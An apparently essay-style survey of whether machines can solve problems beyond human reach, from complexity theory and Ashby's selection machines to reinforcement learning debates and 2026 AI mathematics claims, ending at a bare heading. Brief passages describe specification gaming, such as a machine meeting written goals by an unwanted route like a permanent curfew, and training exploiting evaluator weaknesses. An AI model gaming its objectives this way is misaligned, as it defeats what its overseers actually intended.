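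NP-hardness describes how hard a type of problem is in its worst cases. If each of the host's conditions involves only two people, a quick method works even for a hundred guests. Given "invite Ann or Ben", leaving out Ann means inviting Ben, which may mean leaving out Cara. The host can follow these consequences until they contradict one another or stop. Many lists with longer conditions are easy too, so we can't tell whether a particular problem is hard just from knowing that its type is NP-hard.

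### A claimed proof about human-like machines

This distinction is central to a recent dispute. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that no feasible method exists.

Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to create such a system by learning from data. She works under idealised conditions. She can sample pairs, each made up of a situation and what a person did in it, and has to find a program no longer than some limit K. The program must behave suitably more often than chance:

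probability of suitable behaviour ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours and |B_s| is the number that suit situation s. If two behaviours out of ten are suitable, a random choice succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and the program has to beat that by ε(n). This margin may shrink as n, the size of the situations, increases, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr Ingenia's method may sometimes fail to find such a program. This is a low standard, so a proof that nobody could meet it would be striking.

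Van Rooij and colleagues start from another learning problem, which other research has shown to be intractable. Someone receives examples with yes-or-no labels, and a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to decide which is true. If Dr Ingenia had a method that always worked, she could run it on these examples and see whether it found a successful program. That would solve the intractable problem, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she cannot have such a method. A report in Neerlandistiek (2024) on a talk by van Rooij adds the important qualification that the result holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

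Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the argument. The examples in the intractable problem can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including the scrambled output of a cryptographic program. Dr Ingenia's examples come only from human behaviour, which has much more structure. Chess players, for instance, mostly make legal moves. A method could therefore work on human behaviour and fail on the scrambled examples. Van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no feasible method can learn every pattern of this very general kind.

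Guerzhoy also points out that the same reasoning would "prove" that no computer can learn to recognise the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, although neural networks do this well. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey, which is a trivial task.

Defenders of the proof might reply that people can follow any algorithm with pencil and paper, so some human behaviour is as hard to learn as any scrambled pattern. Guerzhoy answers that training data could include the written steps, which would make learning easier. Leaving them out may make the task impossible for uninteresting reasons, just as nobody can predict a coded message without the secret key. He claims only that van Rooij and colleagues have not ruled out machines learning human-like cognition, not that he has proved it possible. His reply seems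 to me decisive against the proof as it stands.

Even a successful repair would not connect human-like behaviour to the range of problems humans can solve, since a machine can solve a problem without behaving as a person would. Landgrebe and Smith's case for a permanent limit has the same gap. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, a new defence of their book, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reject the argument that a computer could match people by simulating the physics of the brain, and attribute some of the rise in machines' scores to leaked test questions and badly built tests. No theorem establishes their main premise, which is still a claim about what future science will be able to model.

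### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue for specialised machines. Suppose a learner has seen the answers to some yes-or-no questions and must predict the rest. According to the theorem, every learning method predicts the remaining answers with the same average accuracy if every possible pattern of answers counts equally.

For example, suppose two learners see the answers yes, yes, yes and have to predict the fourth. One predicts that the pattern will continue and the other that it will break. Only two complete patterns fit what they have seen, one ending in yes and one in no, so each learner is right about one of them. More questions do not help, because every pattern in which a prediction is right has an otherwise identical counterpart in which it is wrong.

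Some patterns are more common in the world than others. In a photograph, neighbouring points usually have similar colours, and a cat looks much the same whether it is on the left or the right. Guerzhoy explains that one type of neural network learns quickly from natural images because its design suits such regularities. The network would do no better than chance, on average, if every possible arrangement of labels were equally likely. People's expectations about objects, faces and language likewise help them because those expectations are mostly right. The theorem therefore explains why every learner needs suitable assumptions, but it does not prevent a machine from having the same assumptions as a brain.

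### Which limits separate people from machines

The no-free-lunch theorem applies to both people and machines. As far as anyone has shown, so do the limits set by the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Those limits would apply to machines but not people only if the human mind surpasses every machine, which Gödel believed but could not prove.

Even then, the separation might apply only to computers. Penrose infers that consciousness arises from quantum processes and that explaining it may take a revolution in physics, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. If brains use a physical process that no computer can imitate, engineers might eventually build a device that uses it too. Most people would still call that device a machine, even though it would not be a Turing machine.

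Computers can feasibly solve larger problems than people can, but their speed helps less when each extra guest doubles the work. In a year without sleep, someone who checked one guest list a second could try every combination of 24 possible guests, and a computer that checked 10^18 a second could do the same for only 84. A good method can matter more than speed. If every condition involves only two people, the host with a hundred possible guests can find a suitable list by hand, or discover that there is none, while the computer would need thousands of years to try every list.

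## Whether a machine can exceed its designers and its training data

As far as anyone has shown, the limits on problem-solving that mathematicians have proved apply to people as well as machines. Another proposed limit would apply only to machines. People design machines and write most of the text that language models learn from, so perhaps machines can solve only problems within "human range", meaning those that people have solved or know how to solve.

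### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Lovelace's claim could mean simply that a machine follows its program, which is true of every digital computer. It could also mean that a machine cannot solve a problem its programmer cannot solve, but this stronger claim does not follow from the first. A programmer who does not know whether 1,000,003 is prime can tell a computer to divide it by every smaller number greater than 1, and the computer will find that it is prime. But the programmer knew the method and could have used it himself with enough patience, so a defender of Lovelace can reply that the machine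 only saved him time.

Turing answered Lovelace in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He considered the claim that a machine can never take people by surprise. Machines often surprised him, he wrote, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought the claim rested on the false assumption that someone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. The rules of chess determine White's best first move, for example, but nobody knows for certain what it is.

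A machine's ability to surprise people is weak evidence that it can exceed its designers, since dice can surprise people too. Turing's proposal for a learning machine is a better argument. He suggested building a machine comparable to a child's mind and educating it, partly by reward and punishment. He expected its teacher to know very little about what was going on inside it. Such a machine would still follow its program, but its abilities would also depend on its education. That alone does not show that the machine could surpass its teacher.

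### A test instead of a skill

In his 1952 paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?*, the British psychiatrist W. R. Ashby asked whether a machine could show better judgement than its designer. He set aside the possibility that it might win simply by examining more moves than a person can.

Ashby argued that a machine could play chess better than its designer, provided that it learns from results. It varies its way of playing at random and keeps only the variations that win. The designer has to build in a test for winning, which the rules of chess supply, but he does not need to play well or know why a variation works. *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter that collects several of Ashby's papers, relates this to an old argument for the existence of God, which assumes that a thing cannot show more design than its maker put into it. Ashby's machine would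 be a counterexample to that assumption, because its extra skill would come from its experience of play.

In 1956 Ashby extended the idea to problems beyond the human intellect, in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*. He thought producing candidate answers was easy. He calculated that if the left and right turns of colliding molecules stood for symbols in a code, the collisions in every cubic centimetre of air would produce the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 more than a hundred thousand times a second. They would also produce countless false equations. The harder task is to reject the false ones, which a child who doodles equations must learn to do to become a mathematician.

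Ashby turned to the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. He compared this to a medieval engineer's belief that no machine can give out more work than a man puts in. A stoker shoveling coal can keep a whole factory running, because his small effort releases the much larger energy in the coal. A small selection can likewise lead to a much larger one. In Ashby's example, he decides which of two plumbers to call, Green or Brown, which settles one yes-or-no question, or one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits, since 2^15.6 is about 50,000.

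Ashby had already built a small machine on this principle, the Homeostat. Its four boxes acted on one another, and each had a needle that was supposed to stay in the middle. Whenever the needles strayed, the machine tried new settings from a stock of about 300,000, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. It stopped when it found settings that kept all four needles steady. Ashby had specified what counted as success without knowing which settings would achieve it.

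Random search becomes hopeless as problems grow. If a solution has a thousand parts, each with a hundred possible settings, there are 100^1000 combinations. But if the test can check each part separately, the machine needs at most 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one a second. Ashby hoped that many social and economic problems would break up this way. His method shows that a machine can exceed its designer in principle, but whether it does so in a reasonable time depends on how much the test reveals about a partly correct solution.

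### Checkers and Go

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that learned to beat him. Wiener (1960) explained how such programs work in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. They score a position by adding up several weighted factors, such as the number of pieces and how freely they can move. From time to time the machine stops playing and calculates which weights would best have separated the games it won from those it lost.

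Suppose the score is three points for each extra piece plus one for each extra move available. A position with one extra piece and two fewer moves scores 3 − 2 = 1, so the program favors it. If the program often loses from such positions, it might raise the second weight to two, without anyone telling it that it was undervaluing mobility. The same position then scores 3 − 4 = −1, and the program avoids it.

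According to Wiener, after some hours of play these programs played markedly better than the people who had written them. They were still clumsy at the end of a game because they used the same weights throughout, and they could consider only the factors on the programmer's list. Even so, he concluded that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and he rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it.

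Samuel wrote in the journal *Science* in September 1960 that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except when a machine malfunctions (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). His own program seemed to refute this. He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules that the programmer specified.

Wiener and Samuel were largely talking about different things. Samuel was right that his program had no aims of its own, since he had given it the goal of winning at checkers and the method for adjusting its weights. But he had not put in the weights it used to beat him, and did not know them. If everything that follows from a program and its experience counts as something the programmer put in, Samuel's claim is true of any possible machine and so sets no limit on what machines can solve. In *The Future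 of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel commented on another paper by Wiener and called Wiener's concern with the dangers of automation an "obsession". But he agreed that computers were taking over many tasks that people had thought only humans could do.

In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go starting from the rules and random moves, with no human games to study and no list of factors like Samuel's. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. At each turn the program used the network to search ahead, which usually led to a better move than the network alone would have chosen. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search had found and the results of the games. After three days and nearly five million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players,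 in 2016.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same kind to imitate strong human players. It was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting human moves but worse at playing Go. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners, and later preferred some that they did not use. Its designers supplied the search procedure and the form of the network, among other things, but none of them could play at that level. So neither the designers' skill nor human examples need limit a machine that has a perfect test of success and can practise millions of times, though few problems outside games offer both.

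### Learning from human examples

A language model starts by imitating the many people who wrote its training data. It can produce better results than any of them achieves alone, because their mistakes may cancel out.

Suppose three judges are each right 60 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right in 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6 per cent of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 43.2 per cent, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if all the judges make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time, no matter how many judges there are.

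A model can take a vote of this kind without anyone programming it to count. For each chess position, a model trained on human games gives every possible move a probability, roughly the share of players who would choose it. When a setting called temperature is 1, the model chooses each move about as often as people did. When the temperature is near 0, it almost always chooses the most popular move. If 40 per cent of players find the best move and the rest divide evenly among six mistakes, a model at a low temperature finds the best move almost every time.

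In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with small networks trained on chess games from the website Lichess. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The networks received the moves as text, without the rules. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three of its levels.

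At a temperature of 0.001, the networks limited to games by players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. On the usual formula, a 500-point lead means the first network would score about 95 per cent against the best players it learned from. At higher temperatures this advantage shrank or disappeared. Zhang and colleagues also proved that in an idealised version of the experiment, a model that reproduces its sources' choices in their original proportions cannot do better than the best of them, because its average result is the average of theirs.

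Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first network's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play sensibly until they make a serious blunder, and different players make different blunders.

The third network did not exceed 1500. Zhang and colleagues found that moves in common positions varied less in its training games than in the weaker players' games, and suggest that the network therefore had fewer independent mistakes to average out. They also warn that removing errors does not show that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert. The successful networks outplayed the people they learned from but only reached the level of an ordinary amateur, far below the best human players.

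A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), adds two other ways in which a model can exceed the sources it imitates. The researchers created a large network of facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could have already been trained on them, and had simulated experts write about them. Each expert knew some facts and was wrong about others.

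In one experiment, every expert knew only 20 per cent of the facts, but a model trained on the writings of 100 experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. This is possible because the experts' wrong answers differ. If 20 experts give the right country for a city and the other 80 spread their answers over dozens of other countries, the right answer is still the most common one.

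However, real people often share misconceptions, which voting will not remove. A model can still learn the truth if people write more about subjects they know, because the experts on a subject will then outnumber the others writing about it. In simulations where experts mostly kept to their own subjects, a model could become almost perfectly accurate even though each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts.

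In the most demanding experiment, a model had to supply facts that no expert knew. One expert might know who wrote a certain song and another where that person was born, but neither could say where the song's writer was born. A model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, answered 34 per cent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for simple guessing strategies. More varied wording in the training texts raised the result to 37 per cent, and letting the model write down the intermediate step raised it to more than 60 per cent.

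Abreu and colleagues point out that a group of people can do all these things too, by voting, sending a question to the right specialist or pooling their knowledge. The experiments therefore show that a model can exceed each of its sources, but not that it can exceed what the sources could achieve together. Still, nobody has combined every pair of facts that people have written down, so a model that combines them well could solve problems that people have not solved. Abreu and colleagues leave out what they call "skill discovery", which is closer to what AlphaGo Zero did.

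### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

In mathematics and programming, developers can combine imitation with Ashby's method. A model that has learned to predict text, called the base model, makes several attempts at each problem, and a program checks the final answer or runs the code. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and they disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or only brings out those the base model already had.

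The dispute turns on how many attempts a model gets. Suppose a model solves a particular problem in a proportion p of its attempts. The probability that it succeeds at least once in k independent attempts is called pass@k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the probability of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92 per cent. If training then raises the chance per attempt to 60 per cent, anyone who sees only one attempt before training and one after will think the model has gained a new ability, although training may only have made a rare answer common.

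Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions further trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The models came mainly from the Qwen2.5 family and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The further-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

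Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves one problem 1 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent, and training raises the first figure to 90 per cent but lowers the second to zero. Average success on one attempt rises from 1.5 to 45 per cent. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would solve both most of the time, while the trained model could solve only the first.

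Lucky guesses could explain the base models' successes on later attempts at mathematics problems, since the checker tests only the final answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for the hardest problems in a set of school arithmetic problems. The base model had answered 25 of them correctly, and for 24 of those it had produced at least one correct chain of reasoning. They also found that the base model gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, so it could well have written them itself. They concluded that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve.

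They found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, does not have this limit. A 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. This shows that a small model can acquire abilities from a teacher, but not where the teacher got them. DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning.

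*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the argument that reinforcement learning can only select among word choices the base model could already have made, which seems to support Yue and colleagues. But a language model normally gives every possible continuation some probability, however small, so in theory the base model could have written anything. The more serious obstacle is practical, because training cannot reward a solution the model never produces.

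Suppose a solution has ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. It will complete the solution once in ten billion attempts, or practically never. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90 per cent, the model will complete the solution in about 35 per cent of attempts. A problem that was out of reach has become feasible, whether the result is called a new ability or ten improved old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends a view of this kind, that training on sub-tasks a model can solve builds complex solutions that the base model lacked. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for a curriculum, a planned sequence of training tasks.

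Some experiments support this more hopeful view. ProRL, a 2025 project at Nvidia, trained models for much longer than usual. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that the longer training lastingly expanded the set of problems the models could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar tasks, but brought no further progress on others.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem in every round. If one of the eight attempts succeeds, the model's chance of solving the problem on any one attempt is probably around 1/8, so it is already practically certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can make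 the first attempt more likely to succeed, but it adds almost nothing to the set of problems the model can solve. It also concentrates the model on a few approaches, so that it can no longer solve some other problems.

They followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. A few of the new successes could be luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has about a 60 per cent chance of failing all 256. But when Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, the model's score at 256 attempts rose above the base model's on two hard test sets. Because there are no successes to reward, this training makes the failed answers less likely, which makes other answers more likely.

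They then designed a method that concentrates training on unsolved problems. On AIME 2025, a competition exam with 30 questions, it raised the score at 256 attempts from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, a gain of only three questions. On two other difficult sets it roughly matched the base model at 256 attempts, which was still better than ordinary training, and it gave up some accuracy on the first attempt.

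Bangera and Gupta (2026) take the opposite view in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*. They tested OLMo-2-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on school arithmetic at 13 points during its training. Its score rose slightly, both with one attempt at each problem and with 256. They also planted mistakes in the model's working and trained simple programs to detect them from the numbers inside the network. Detection became no easier as training went on, and they concluded that training changes which answers the model gives but not how it reasons.

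Their evidence supports a narrower claim than their title makes. The test at 256 attempts used 128 problems, so the rise from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent is again a difference of only three problems. Their earliest measurement came after 200 steps of training, when some of the change may already have happened. A model could also learn to solve more problems without getting any better at representing mistakes in arithmetic.

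| Model and test | Training | Solved in one attempt, start → end (%) | Solved in 256 attempts, start → end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B, school arithmetic (Bangera and Gupta) | Ordinary | 58.0 → 61.3 | 94.5 → 96.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 (Chen and colleagues) | Ordinary (GRPO) | 64.5 → 77.5 | 96.2 → 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 (Chen and colleagues) | Focused on unsolved problems | 64.5 → 75.6 | 96.2 → 96.6 |
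| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 (Chen and colleagues) | Ordinary (GRPO) | 7.4 → 10.8 | 53.3 → 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 (Chen and colleagues) | Focused on unsolved problems | 7.4 → 9.9 | 53.3 → 63.3 |

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* calls the outcome of training "highly contingent" on how close the base model already is to solving the task. Training mostly makes the model more reliable at tasks it can already solve, but may produce new behaviour at the edge of its competence. This view fits the evidence better than a general claim that training does or does not create new abilities. None of these experiments used a model larger than 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

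Comparisons of trained models with their base models also measure the wrong limit for comparing machines with people. Even if training never takes a model beyond its base model, the base model's range is not the same as the human range. A base model that has learned from millions of people might, in one attempt out of 200, write a correct argument that nobody has thought of. A checker could pick it out, and training could then make such arguments common. Ashby's air molecules are the extreme case, since they contain every answer but have no skill. A generator's problem-solving ability depends on how often it produces a good answer and whether anything can recognise it.

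### When no reliable test exists

A reliable test can remove mistakes that most people share, but taking the majority answer cannot. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p. A model that follows the majority may repeat their mistake, but a simple check rejects it, because with a 10p ball the bat would cost £1.10 and the two together £1.20. The right answer, 5p, passes the check even if few people gave it.

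Tests differ in how much they guarantee. A program that checks every step of a formal proof can confirm a proof that no person has found, while one that checks only the final number will also accept a lucky guess. The form of an answer can also affect its score. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it appeared in any box where the model had written a result, and this raised the base model's scores on every test set. They infer that some of the apparent gains from short periods of training come from presenting answers in the expected way.

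When there is no independent test, developers can reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers or for giving answers that another model rates highly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that as the reward becomes less independent of the model, the measured gains depend more on the base model, the choice of tasks and weaknesses in the evaluator that training can exploit. If a model's most common answer is wrong, rewarding that answer will only make the model give it more consistently. Developers also can't count on skills carrying over from subjects with good tests. The survey reports that reasoning learned through verifiable rewards helps much less with general questions than with problems whose answers a program can check.

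People can act as the test instead. The machine is not limited to what they could produce themselves, since a diner can tell which of two soups is better without being able to cook either. With enough comparisons, a model might learn to draft better sick-leave policies than any of its judges could. But it can improve only in ways that the judges notice. If they prefer a policy that sounds generous and overlook a clause that will cause trouble later, training will favour the generous wording and will not correct the clause.

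Testing against real outcomes would avoid this, but a firm that tried a new policy every winter would have only ten results after ten years, whereas AlphaGo Zero had millions in three days. Ashby recommended searching in a model of the world instead. The astronomers Le Verrier and Adams had done this when they calculated where Neptune was before anyone looked for it with a telescope. They had accurate laws of motion to work from, but nobody has equally accurate laws for how employees will respond to a sick-leave policy.

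A precise test can also measure the wrong thing. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles he can't sell. Ashby's example of a goal is a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. A machine might meet all three conditions in a way nobody had thought of, such as a permanent curfew with compulsory work. It would have exceeded its designers at meeting the conditions they wrote down, but it wouldn't have produced the society they wanted.

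## Open problems that machines have solved

A correct proof settles a question however it was found, so mathematics is the field where it is easiest to tell whether a machine has solved a problem that had defeated people. Machines often solved such problems in 2026.

People posed these problems, so a machine that solves one is still working within the range of problems humans have addressed. Whether people could have solved them too is less obvious, and depends partly on whether the machine used a method people already had, an idea that experts call new, or a process that nobody can follow.

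### Three older cases

The 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem solved an open problem by a known method. In 1879, Alfred Kempe had tried to show that every map contains one of a few arrangements of countries, and that none of these could occur in a smallest map needing five colours, but his proof contained a mistake. Appel and Haken followed the same plan with many more arrangements and had a computer check them.

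McCune's program came closer to producing an original idea when it proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996. After searching for about eight days, it found a proof that specialists had missed for decades and that was short enough for a person to check. But Steve Winker had already narrowed the search by showing that the conjecture would follow from either of two simpler conditions, and the program proved one of them.

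Chess endgame tables list the outcome of every position with only a few pieces left. To make one, a program starts from all the checkmates and works backwards. It marks each position in which White can give checkmate at once, then each position in which every Black move leads to a marked one, and so on until no more positions qualify. Experts had long believed that a king and knight could usually hold out against a king and two bishops. In 1983 Ken Thompson's tables showed that the bishops almost always win, though they may need 66 moves. Later tables include a seven-piece position in which one side can force mate in 549 moves. Nobody can explain most of the moves except by pointing to the table, even though the method that produced it is easy to understand.

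### AlphaEvolve and the Erdős problems

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works much as Ashby suggested. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions go on to the next round. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of numbers. The textbook method takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice reduces the four-by-four problem to 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 for tables of complex numbers.

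DeepMind tried the system on about 50 open problems and reported that it matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. The goal in many of these problems is to achieve a larger or smaller number than anyone has before, which suits a machine that learns from scores.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which have become a popular test for language models. It can be hard to know which of them are open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, replied that he had marked them as open only because he knew of no solution. GPT-5's search was useful, but it had found solutions that people had already published, and Weil deleted his post.

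Erdős himself often posed a conjecture that had already been disproved. It concerned sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same difference. In {1, 2, 4}, the differences are 1, 2 and 3. On a clock face with seven hours, going the other way round gives 6, 5 and 4, so every distance from 1 to 6 occurs exactly once. Erdős conjectured that any finite set without repeated differences could be extended to a set like this on some clock. In 2025 Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon found that {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} is a counterexample. While writing up their result, they discovered that Marshall Hall had published a different counterexample about thirty years before Erdős first asked. People had therefore found both counterexamples before Alexeev and Mixon had ChatGPT write the code for the formal proofs.

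Machines have since helped solve Erdős problems that really were open. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops the formal-proof language Lean, lists some that people and AI systems had solved together by January 2026. De Toffoli and Duede report in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that in May AI disproved a conjecture Erdős had posed 80 years earlier.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite within a finite time, which is called a blowup. Real water cannot do this, so the equations would no longer describe the flow if a blowup occurred.

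Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains why this was hard to settle in three dimensions. Mathematicians can track the fluid's total energy, but a fixed amount of energy can squeeze into ever smaller and faster whirls. A whirl that shrinks to half its width in every direction contains an eighth as much fluid, which can move about 2.8 (√8) times as fast with the same energy. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to this problem, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems.

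On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had proved that a blowup can happen. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the solution as a vortex that spirals towards a point and stretches along its axis. The vortex speeds up as it shrinks, and several terms in the equations grow without limit. But they cancel exactly, so the outside force on the fluid stays smooth.

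OpenAI used agents, which are copies of a model that work on a task and send one another messages. Nearly 100 of them spent about 50 hours on a problem related to Navier–Stokes, about fluids without friction. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, and another model took 17 more hours to write the formal proof. The Navier–Stokes agents produced roughly 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million each.

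People had supplied much of the strategy. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had worked out over several years how to build an external force that drives a fluid to a blowup. On 7 September, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used this approach, with AI's help, to produce a blowup in a frictionless fluid. OpenAI announced its own result within a day. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts that he and Alpöge kept in its coding tool. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release.

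Mathematicians had expected a solution soon. Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone agreed this would be the next Millennium problem to be solved (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). The result is therefore good evidence that machines can find an answer before people do, but weak evidence that they can solve problems people could not.

The Clay Institute's statement offers four routes to the prize. Two require a proof that smooth flows last for ever. The other two require a proof that they can break down, and allow an outside force to push the fluid. Most experts wanted to know what happens without that force. Howlett reports that on 17 September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's blowup disappears once the force is removed, so its method cannot answer that question. The system had met the written conditions, but many people who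 cared about the problem were disappointed by how it did so.

The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". In November Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a blowup with no outside force, but did not release the numerical data needed to check a key step.

### The October manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family answered one of those problems, the model succeeded about 9 per cent of the time. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely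 computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Corrections began the next day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. About 42 per cent of the main results had formal proofs at that point, and mathematicians still had to check the rest by reading them.

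OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. It did not publish the prompts, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT advised people to treat such claims as unverified until others could use the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. His doubt is about how much help the model had. A proof can be correct even if people guided the machine towards it, but it is then weaker evidence of what the machine can do alone.

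Three more claims followed on 26 October. One was that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns problems like choosing a guest list to satisfy many three-person conditions, and it holds that the work in the worst cases grows by at least some fixed factor greater than 1 with each extra guest. If it is false, there are methods that bring this factor as close to 1 as desired, although that alone would not make the problem quick to solve. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI published the model's argument so that experts could study it.

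OpenAI also said that its model had solved part of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, can be made mathematically rigorous. The company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it. It is too early to count this as a solution until mathematicians outside the committee can examine the proof.

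### The Riemann hypothesis

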